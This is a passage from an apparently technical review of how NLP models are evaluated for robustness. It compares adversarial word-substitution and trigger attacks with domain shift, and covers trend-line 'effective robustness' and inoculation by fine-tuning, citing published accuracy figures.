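Yang and colleagues filled all four cells for three pairs of datasets, although the scores are spread over several tables and the paper does not report an interaction. They ran the attacks directly on the evaluated model, using 1,000 test examples per dataset. The table shows their results for BAE, an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacements for important words. The model keeps more of its correct answers under BAE than under TextFooler, so floor effects are weaker. MR and SST-2 contain short extracts from film reviews, and Yelp contains restaurant reviews. The interactions are calculated from the published accuracies and attack success rates.

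| Home → other domain | Original accuracy | Attack success at home | Unperturbed accuracy | Attack success in other domain | Interaction (points of accuracy) | Difference in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 89.6% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 82.6% | −6.5 | +7.6 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 92.0% | 57.1% | 92.5% | 63.7% | +6.4 | +6.6 |
| MR → SST-2 | 84.4% | 62.1% | 90.7% | 62.8% | +4.6 | +0.7 |

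As with the book model on magazine reviews, the attack on SNLI broke a larger share of correct answers but lowered accuracy by fewer points. For SST-2 and Yelp, it barely matters whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of correct answers, because the model was about equally accurate on both datasets before the attack. This pair is the clearest case of an attack doing more damage outside the training domain. It also shows that a model can lose almost no accuracy to domain shift and still be easier to attack in the new domain.

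MR and SST-2 hardly count as separate domains. SST-2 comes from the same collection of extracts as MR, so a model trained on MR may have seen some of the test texts. That could explain why its accuracy rose.

Another of the study's models, a BERT trained on Yelp, helps to show whether attacks succeed more often on Yelp simply because its reviews are easier to attack. Like the target drop for clean accuracy, comparing it with the model trained on SST-2 keeps the test domain fixed and changes the training domain. BAE succeeded on 55.4% of Yelp reviews against the model trained on Yelp and 63.7% against the one trained on SST-2. Yelp reviews therefore aren't especially vulnerable to BAE, and the extra 8.3 points probably reflect the SST-2 model's unfamiliarity with them. For the white-box attack SemAttack, the success rate against the SST-2 model rose from 86.4% on SST-2 to 95.8% on Yelp, but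 it was already 93.6% on Yelp against the model trained there, so most of the rise seems to come from the text itself.

The study's main purpose was to test label smoothing, which trains a model to predict probabilities less extreme than 0 and 1. Under TextFooler, smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from 96.4% to 88.9% on SST-2, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% on Yelp. Under SemAttack, it helped a great deal on both datasets, lowering the rate from 86.4% to 54.1% on SST-2 and from 95.8% to 68.2% on Yelp. A developer who tested only on SST-2 would have overestimated how well smoothing defends against TextFooler on Yelp, but would have been roughly right about SemAttack.

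### A training change that helps in one cell and hurts in another

Gokhale and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI in five ways and measured three of the four cells, omitting attacked text from other domains. The other-domain score averages three sets of tests designed to expose weaknesses in sentence-pair models. The edited-text score averages six fixed procedures for editing SNLI test examples, such as swapping characters or replacing words with synonyms. The last column is calculated from the others.

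| Training | Home, unedited | Other domain, unedited | Home, edited | Cost of edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.7% | 79.7% | 10.0 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 7.8 |
| SNLI with altered copies added | 87.2% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 7.2 |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 1.7 |
| Filtering | 62.6% | 65.8% | 64.3% | −1.7 |

Filtering used AFLite to discard the 90% of training examples that were easiest for simple classifiers. It gave the best accuracy in other domains and by far the worst on edited text, and Gokhale and colleagues conclude that it hurts adversarial robustness. The table only partly supports this, because the filtered model mostly lost accuracy on SNLI itself. It was already 27.0 points worse on unedited SNLI text, and the edits did not lower its accuracy further. In a direct attack with BAE, the average number of queries needed to fool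 it fell only from 53.6 to 51.1.

Even that subtraction may be unreliable. On CheckList, one of the six recipes, the filtered model scored 72.3%, nearly 10 points higher than on unedited text, and the debiased model scored 89.2%, 7.4 points higher. Edits are unlikely to help that much, so the edited and unedited scores may come from different texts or training runs. The fixed recipes also don't search for the model's mistakes, so they are closer to a random-edit control than to an attack.

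The missing cell matters for choosing between these models. If the edits lowered accuracy by as many points in other domains as they did in-domain, the SNLI-only model would score about 52% on edited text from other domains and the filtered model about 67%. Filtering would then be the better choice for such text, the opposite of what the in-domain scores suggest, but only running the test would show whether this is true. The trade-off also doesn't extend to every task. In question answering, filtering lowered all three scores: from 63.8% to 49.6% in-domain, from 32.9% to 21.4% in other domains, and from 59.5% to 47.4% on edited questions.

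The relation between adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift also varies for images. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between the two, but identifies conditions in which adversarial perturbations improve performance under distribution shift.

### Varying the training history instead

Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, studied ten models on three datasets of biased text, covering hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They compared models fine-tuned on 600 examples from one dataset with models first trained on 12,000 examples from another. They then ran direct attacks on both groups, using the dataset each model was last trained on. Every model had trained on the kind of text it was tested on, so both other-domain cells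 are missing. The study measures how earlier training on a different dataset affects robustness on the final one.

Earlier training often made models easier to attack. For BERT on gender bias, it raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.8% but also raised the average success rate of two attacks from 43.6% to 55.8%. But for Phi-2, one of the larger models, the success rate on political bias fell from 59.1% to 51.3%.

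Whether earlier training appears to reduce robustness also depends on the measure. With earlier training, GPT-2-medium's accuracy on gender bias rose from 74.3% to 80.6%, and the attacks' success rate rose from 45.2% to 49.1%. Its after-attack accuracy still went up slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%, because the model lost a larger share of its correct answers but had more of them to begin with. The paper mostly reports percentage changes in the success rate, which look large when the starting rate is low. For GPT-2, one training sequence raised the success rate of A2T, a gradient-based attack, from 16.4% to 29.8%, an increase of 82%. The same sequence raised TextFooler's rate from 63.0% to 70.8%, an increase of 12%.

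Another experiment comes closer to a change of domain. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, then on political bias, then on gender bias, and retested it on hate speech. Its accuracy had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9%, presumably because the later training had overwritten some of what it had learned. Its accuracy under the A2T attack, however, went from 54.3% to 55.0%. The attack therefore lowered accuracy by 23.8 points before the later training and by 14.9 points after it, so the interaction is negative. The attack also removed a smaller share of the model's correct answers after the later training, so the smaller drop can't be explained just by the model having fewer correct answers to lose.

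### Detectors attacked in unseen domains

By contrast, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Kill two birds with one stone*, reported only the other-domain cells, with no clean or attacked score for the home domain. They trained detectors to distinguish human-written abstracts on arXiv from ones written by ChatGPT, then tested them on text from other sources. For three of these sources, they also replaced 20% of the words with synonyms or had another model paraphrase the AI-generated text.

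Their own detector, DP-Net, trains on text representations with added noise. On Reddit text, its F1 score was 90.2 before any edits, 89.5 after synonym replacement and 62.0 after paraphrasing. F1 here combines the share of AI texts that the detector catches with the share of texts it flags that are AI-written. Paraphrasing clearly caused the large drop, but without a score for paraphrased arXiv abstracts, we can't tell whether the unfamiliar domain made that drop larger.

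F1 is also the only measure with the same label before and after the attack. The other measure is labeled accuracy in the clean table and AUC in the attacked one. These may be the same quantity, because three of DP-Net's clean scores appear as accuracies in one table and as AUCs in another, identical to two decimal places.

On the same Reddit text, synonym replacement raised the F1 of a standard RoBERTa detector from 67.5 to 89.3. Its accuracy before the edits was 51.9%. If the test set had equal numbers of human and AI texts, these scores imply that the detector initially labeled nearly every AI text and about 96% of human texts as AI-generated. At that false-positive rate, its F1 could not have risen above about 67.5. Its answers on human texts must therefore have changed, either because synonyms were replaced in those texts too or because something else about the test was different. If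 synonym replacement lowers the same detector's F1 on arXiv abstracts, the effect changes direction between domains, and no change of scale would remove the interaction.

In a study of machine-text detectors, the attacked cell needs edits to both human and machine text. Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors on two collections and found that reported gains in AUC disappeared when human text received the same attacks as machine text. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unedited human documents as machine-written, detectors flagged up to 100% of attacked human documents. If all the human text in a test is unedited, a detector that reacts to traces of editing can appear to be good at spotting attacked machine text.

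### Moving only the perturbation

An experimenter can also keep the text in its home domain and take only the perturbation from elsewhere. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, using triggers, short phrases that an attacker can put in front of any text. They searched for phrases that sound fairly natural and raise a classifier's loss across many examples. One trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST-2 extracts from 89.0% to 27.0%.

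They then put triggers found on SST-2 in front of IMDB reviews, gave the combined text to a classifier trained on IMDB, and did the same in the other direction.

| Trigger found on | Text and classifier from | Loss on positive reviews (points) | Loss on negative reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 28.9 | 18.1 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 33.7 | 30.1 |

Apart from the trigger, every review comes from the domain that the classifier trained on, so original accuracy is the right baseline and there is no loss from domain shift to subtract. Datta's experiment lacks this cell, in which the surrogate's domain changes but the text's doesn't. However, the result doesn't show how well the classifier would withstand an attack on unfamiliar reviews.

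Triggers carried over from IMDB seem weaker than those found on SST-2. Eight-word triggers found on SST-2 lowered accuracy by 62.1 points on positive extracts and 74.0 on negative ones, about twice as much as the IMDB triggers did. This comparison assumes that the IMDB triggers were also eight words long, which Song and colleagues don't specify.

The design still needs a random-trigger control across datasets. Any eight irrelevant words in front of a review might lower accuracy, particularly in SST-2, where the extracts are short. Song and colleagues tested random triggers only on the dataset where they had chosen them, and kept the most damaging of 256. On SST-2, the best random eight-word phrase from their text generator lowered accuracy by 45.8 points on positive extracts and 42.9 on negative ones, more than the triggers carried over from IMDB did. But that phrase was chosen using the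 evaluated classifier's own answers, so the result doesn't show that the carried triggers were no better than chance. A fair control would average over random phrases of the same length in front of the same reviews. Choosing the best of 256 random phrases on IMDB and testing it on SST-2 would also show how much the gradient search adds to simple selection.

Their SNLI results show how much such a control could matter. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting the most damaging random eight-word phrase before the second sentence lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 0.03%. The full search lowered it to 0.00%. The model may have been right on many of these pairs, since a second sentence that opens with an unrelated claim no longer follows from the first.

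Each trigger also needs testing on both classes. Song and colleagues used one trigger for positive reviews and another for negative ones, so the attacker has to know a review's correct label before choosing a trigger. A phrase that only makes the classifier predict "negative" more often would lower its accuracy on positive reviews and raise it on negative ones, with little effect on average accuracy.

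## Trends across many models and retraining on a few shifted examples

The book model lost 13.5 points on magazine reviews. Plotting many models together can show whether that is a lot for a classifier of its quality, which can't be judged from its own scores alone. Another method is to train a model further on a few of the texts it gets wrong and see how easily the failure goes away.

### Distance from a trend line

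The first method needs many models that perform the same task and share a home domain. The evaluator plots each model's original accuracy, $O$, against its accuracy on one shifted test set, $U$, and fits a line, $f$. A model's effective robustness is its vertical distance from the line:

$$E = U - f(O), \qquad f(O) = a + bO$$

In an invented example, the line is $f(O) = 1.2\,O - 34$, in percentage points. One model scores 90% on the original text and 74% on the shifted text, and another scores 70% and 54%. Both models lose 16 points, but the line predicts 74% for the first and 50% for the second, so the first has an effective robustness of zero and the second has an effective robustness of 4 points.

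Unlike the source drop, $E$ doesn't include difficulty that all the models share, because a harder test set lowers the whole line. However, $E$ only measures robustness relative to other models, so every model can lose 30 points and still have an effective robustness of zero.

A straight line often fits poorly when scores cover a wide range, because accuracy can't rise above 100%. Researchers then apply a probit transform to both scores, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. The fitted relation is

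$$\Phi^{-1}(U) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(O)$$

and the evaluator converts the prediction back to an accuracy before subtracting it from $U$.

### Over 100 question-answering models

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested over 100 models from the public leaderboard of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They built four new test sets by repeating SQuAD's procedure on fresh Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Because the procedure stayed the same, little besides the source of the text changed.

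The new Wikipedia set provides $O'$, the score defined earlier for newly collected home-domain text. Models' F1 scores there differed from their original scores by only 1.5 points on average. The average drops were 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, so most of the two larger drops came from the change of domain. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set and lost only 3.0 points on Amazon, so the reviews were evidently not much harder for people.

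For comparison, they ran the same models on AddOneSent, which adds one distracting sentence to a paragraph, and AddSent, which tries up to five such sentences on each model and keeps the most damaging one. The table shows how well the original scores predicted the new ones. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the fitted line explains, and exact match counts only answers identical to a reference answer. The last column is calculated from the slopes and $R^2$ values and does not appear in the paper.

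| Test text | Slope (F1) | $R^2$ (F1) | $R^2$ (exact match) | Typical distance from the F1 line (Amazon = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.4 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| AddOneSent | 1.48 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| AddSent | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.9 |

When the slope is above 1, better models lose fewer points, so raw drops are a poor way to compare strong models with weak ones. On Amazon reviews, BERT-Large lost 11.9 points and an older model, AllenNLP's BiDAF, lost 21.0. BERT-Large started 15.5 points higher, which at a slope of 1.36 accounts for 5.6 points of the 9.1-point difference. The other 3.5 points would count as greater effective robustness, but on the probit scale, where the slope is 0.95, that advantage shrinks to about 1 point.

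The line can also reveal a real difference between models with similar in-distribution scores. XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD and its variant XLNET-123 scored 94.9, but on Amazon reviews they scored 81.7 and 85.7. XLNet's effective robustness is therefore about 4.3 points lower once its slightly higher SQuAD score is taken into account, whatever the line's intercept.

### What the extra scatter means

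Model scores scatter more widely under the two attacks than under the changes of source. One explanation is that an attack exploits weaknesses particular to each model, so two models with the same original score could lose very different amounts of accuracy. This effect should be clearest under AddSent, because it uses each model's answers to choose the sentence it adds.

AddOneSent chooses its distracting sentence without querying any model, yet its scatter is still 1.6 times that for Amazon reviews. Choosing the worst sentence for each model raises the figure only to 1.9, so that choice can't explain most of the difference. The distracting sentences share words with the question, and models may differ in how much they rely on this overlap.

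The severity of the change could also affect how widely models scatter. Among the natural shifts, scatter grows from the New York Times to Reddit to Amazon, in the same order as the average drop. A natural shift that lowered scores by as many points as AddSent might scatter models just as widely. A fairer comparison would match attacks with natural shifts that cause similar average drops.

The contrast also depends on which score is used. On exact match, the $R^2$ for AddOneSent (0.80) is close to that for Reddit (0.82), though the same calculation still puts AddOneSent's scatter at 1.4 times Amazon's. After a probit transform, the $R^2$ on exact match is 0.81 for AddSent and 0.82 for the New York Times. XLNet contributes to the poor New York Times fit because it lost nearly 10 points of F1 on that test set but 40 points of exact match.

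A tight linear trend across models does not rule out an attack either. If adversarial examples transfer well, they exploit weaknesses that many models share, and those models may all lose accuracy in a predictable way. Scatter around the line is therefore evidence of how differently models respond to a change in the text, whether or not an attacker made it.

Datta's experiment can't supply a trend line because each of its three evaluated models has a different home domain. An evaluator could train several dozen models of different designs on book reviews, then plot their accuracy on book reviews against their accuracy on ordinary, randomly edited and attacked magazine reviews. If the models scattered much more under the attack than under random edits that reduced accuracy by the same amount, that would be better evidence that the attacker's choices affect some models more than others.

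### When better models do worse on shifted text

Accuracy on the original data doesn't always predict accuracy on shifted data, and sometimes the relation is negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a negative relation in a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals and, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets, including the text dataset WildTime-arXiv.

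A feature can help in one domain and mislead in another. For example, "unpredictable" might be praise in a book review but a complaint in a review of car parts. With enough such features, the most accurate model for book reviews would be a bad choice for car part reviews.

For the tissue images, Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and repeatedly retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten rounds. Within almost every network, more rounds slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. This inverse pattern disappeared when they plotted all the networks together using only the ten-round versions. A trend line therefore depends on which models are included, and a model can sometimes land above the line just because its developers stopped training early.

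Pooling different texts can also hide an inverse relation between original accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 710 classifiers of toxic online comments. Classifiers with higher original accuracy also did better across the full shifted test set of 52,823 comments, but the researchers found a subset of about 25,000 on which they tended to do worse.

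They found these comments by searching for a set with a negative correlation, which could have picked up chance patterns, so they used separate groups of models for the search and the final test. Random samples of comments still showed the positive trend, and the most frequently misclassified comments showed only a weak correlation, so the result isn't simply due to hard or mislabelled text.

When accuracy on a shifted test set rises closely in line with accuracy on the original test set across many models, the shifted set may be too easy in one respect. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that many popular benchmarks show this pattern because the shortcuts that models learn do not change in a way that hurts accuracy on the shifted data.

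Differences between strong models in such plots may be mostly noise for the 14 pairings of training and test data that *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* identifies as largely solved. The attacks on question answering remained harder, and the best model still lost 8.8 points of F1 under AddOneSent and 9.7 under AddSent.

The paper also recalculates attack success rates, counting an attack only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged and a detector fails to flag the text. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on the sentence-pair benchmark MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. The 6% figure isn't the share of valid attacks, because the detector was trained on TextFooler's edits and GPT-4 judged the labels with an estimated error of 10% to 20%. But for three of the five attacks tested, the correct label changed in about 40% of the edited texts. If an attack changes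 labels at different rates for different models, the resulting label errors will look like differences in robustness.

### Do the trends hold for large language models?

A model that is above the line on one shifted test set may be below it on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) tested this on OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from MNLI or the similar benchmark SNLI, and tested it on seven other sentence-pair datasets throughout training.

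At each checkpoint $t$, they calculated how far the model's score on test set $d$ was from the score predicted by its home accuracy:

$$e_t^d = U_t^d - f^d(O_t)$$

These are effective robustness scores, except that the points on each plot represent one model at different stages of training rather than different models. The researchers then measured whether the distances for two test sets rose and fell together.

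There was no general pattern. For models trained on MNLI, the correlation between the distances for SNLI and for PAWS, a set of near-identical sentence pairs, was 0.78 for SmolLM 3B but −0.88 for OLMo2 32B. SmolLM's correlations were higher on average than those of the similarly sized OPT model, so the problem may be smaller for some newer models.

Distance from the line doesn't separate the adversarial test sets from those with natural shifts either. HANS and ANLI both contain examples designed to defeat models, and by a count of the published figures, their distances correlate positively in 15 of 16 combinations of model and training data. The distances for HANS and RTE, an ordinary test set, also correlate positively in 15 of 16.

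The choice of curve affects the results. Straight lines left a trend in the distances, so part of the apparent robustness came from a poor fit. Flexible curves removed the trend. The study covers only one task, and contamination is hard to rule out. In an earlier version of the paper, Boglioni and colleagues (2025) couldn't establish whether OPT and OLMo2 had been pretrained on the test sets, although their checks suggested that the models hadn't memorised them outright.

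Pretraining may explain much of a language model's position relative to the line. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture generally had little effect. A language model could therefore be above the line because its pretraining data included more text like the "other" domain.

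The direction of a trend can also change with model size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' accuracy with how often they give the same answer to paraphrased questions. The correlation was −0.51 for models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 for larger ones, so a single trend line would misrepresent both groups. Consistency isn't the same as accuracy on the paraphrases, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

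### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A trend line needs many models, but an evaluator with just one can still investigate why it fails. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose exposing the model to a small dose of the text that defeats it:

1. Train the model on the original data and test it on both ordinary and altered text.
2. Continue training on a small number of altered examples, and stop when accuracy on held-out original text stops improving.
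3. Test the model on both kinds of text again.

If $O_0$ and $A_0$ are the scores on ordinary and altered text before the extra training, and $A_1$ is the later score on altered text, the share of the gap that closes is

$$G = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{O_0 - A_0}$$

The denominator uses the earlier score on ordinary text. Otherwise the gap could seem to close just because the model got worse at its original task.

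Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. If the gap closes and the original score stays the same, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a weakness that training on a few shifted examples can't fix. If the original score falls, the two kinds of text conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains shortcuts that fail on the other.

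They tried this with two models, ESIM and a simpler one, on five "stress tests" made from MNLI. They also tested two question-answering models, BiDAF and QANet, on Adversarial SQuAD, Jia and Liang's collection of paragraphs with distracting sentences.

| Test | How the text differs | Gap after extra training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high |
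| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the second sentence | Over 90% closed with 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | Closed with 100 examples (ESIM) or 750 (simpler model) | Falls substantially |
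| Adversarial SQuAD | Distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph | Over 60% closed with 400 examples (BiDAF) | Falls by 7% |

The recovery may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers tried several learning rates and reported the one that scored best on the altered text. The length-mismatch result is weak evidence about ESIM, because the model's score on that test was only 2.5% lower to begin with.

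### What a closed gap does and doesn't show

If retraining on a few altered examples closes the accuracy gap, the model could learn to handle the altered test from those examples. We would expect this if the text was merely unfamiliar, as when a model trained on book reviews needs to see a few complaints about magazine subscriptions. But a model can learn the patterns in an attacker's edits just as quickly, so a closed gap doesn't show whether domain shift or an attack caused the loss.

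In Adversarial SQuAD, the distracting sentence always comes last. Jia and Liang had already found that models trained on such paragraphs could overcome the attack by ignoring the last sentence, and Liu and colleagues think BiDAF probably did something similar. This would also help explain why its score on the original data fell, since the last sentence of an ordinary paragraph sometimes contains the answer. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses this problem and looks for ways to improve the method for question answering.

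The numerical test has a similar flaw. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples, and it didn't need to, because three rules classify 82% of the 7,596 examples correctly without any calculation, compared with a third for guessing. The first rule predicts "neutral" if the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than", which is correct 95% of the time. The other two rules cover examples where the phrase appears only in the first sentence and examples where it appears in neither.

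A gap that remains after retraining isn't proof of an attack either. Nobody chose the misspellings to fool ESIM in particular, yet it barely adapted to them, even in a version that also processed words letter by letter. Retraining on 400 examples closed most of the gap on Adversarial SQuAD, which was designed to mislead models. Inoculation therefore measures how easily a model can learn to correct a failure, which doesn't reliably indicate whether domain shift or an attack caused it.

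Label proportions can also mislead. Liu and colleagues left out a stress test in which every correct answer is "contradiction", so a model could close the accuracy gap on it by always giving that answer.

### Inoculating the book model

The method becomes more informative when an evaluator compares several doses. For Datta's experiment, an evaluator could make four copies of the book model and train each on 100 additional reviews, all different from the test reviews:

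- ordinary book reviews, to measure the effect of extra training alone
- ordinary magazine reviews
- magazine reviews with random edits
- magazine reviews edited by the attacker.

One would then test each copy on new reviews of all four kinds. If retraining on ordinary magazine reviews raised unperturbed accuracy well above 0.745 but left after-attack accuracy near 0.395, unfamiliar subject matter would be unlikely to explain the remaining loss. If retraining on randomly edited reviews helped against the attack as much as retraining on attacked ones, the model's main problem would probably be odd wording.

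If only the attacked reviews helped, the evaluator would still need to test what the model had learned from them, using a second attack that chooses its replacement words differently. A model that had learned patterns in the first attack's word choices would do little better against the second, while one that had stopped relying on misleading words should improve against both. In a direct attack, the evaluator would also have to rerun the search on the retrained model.
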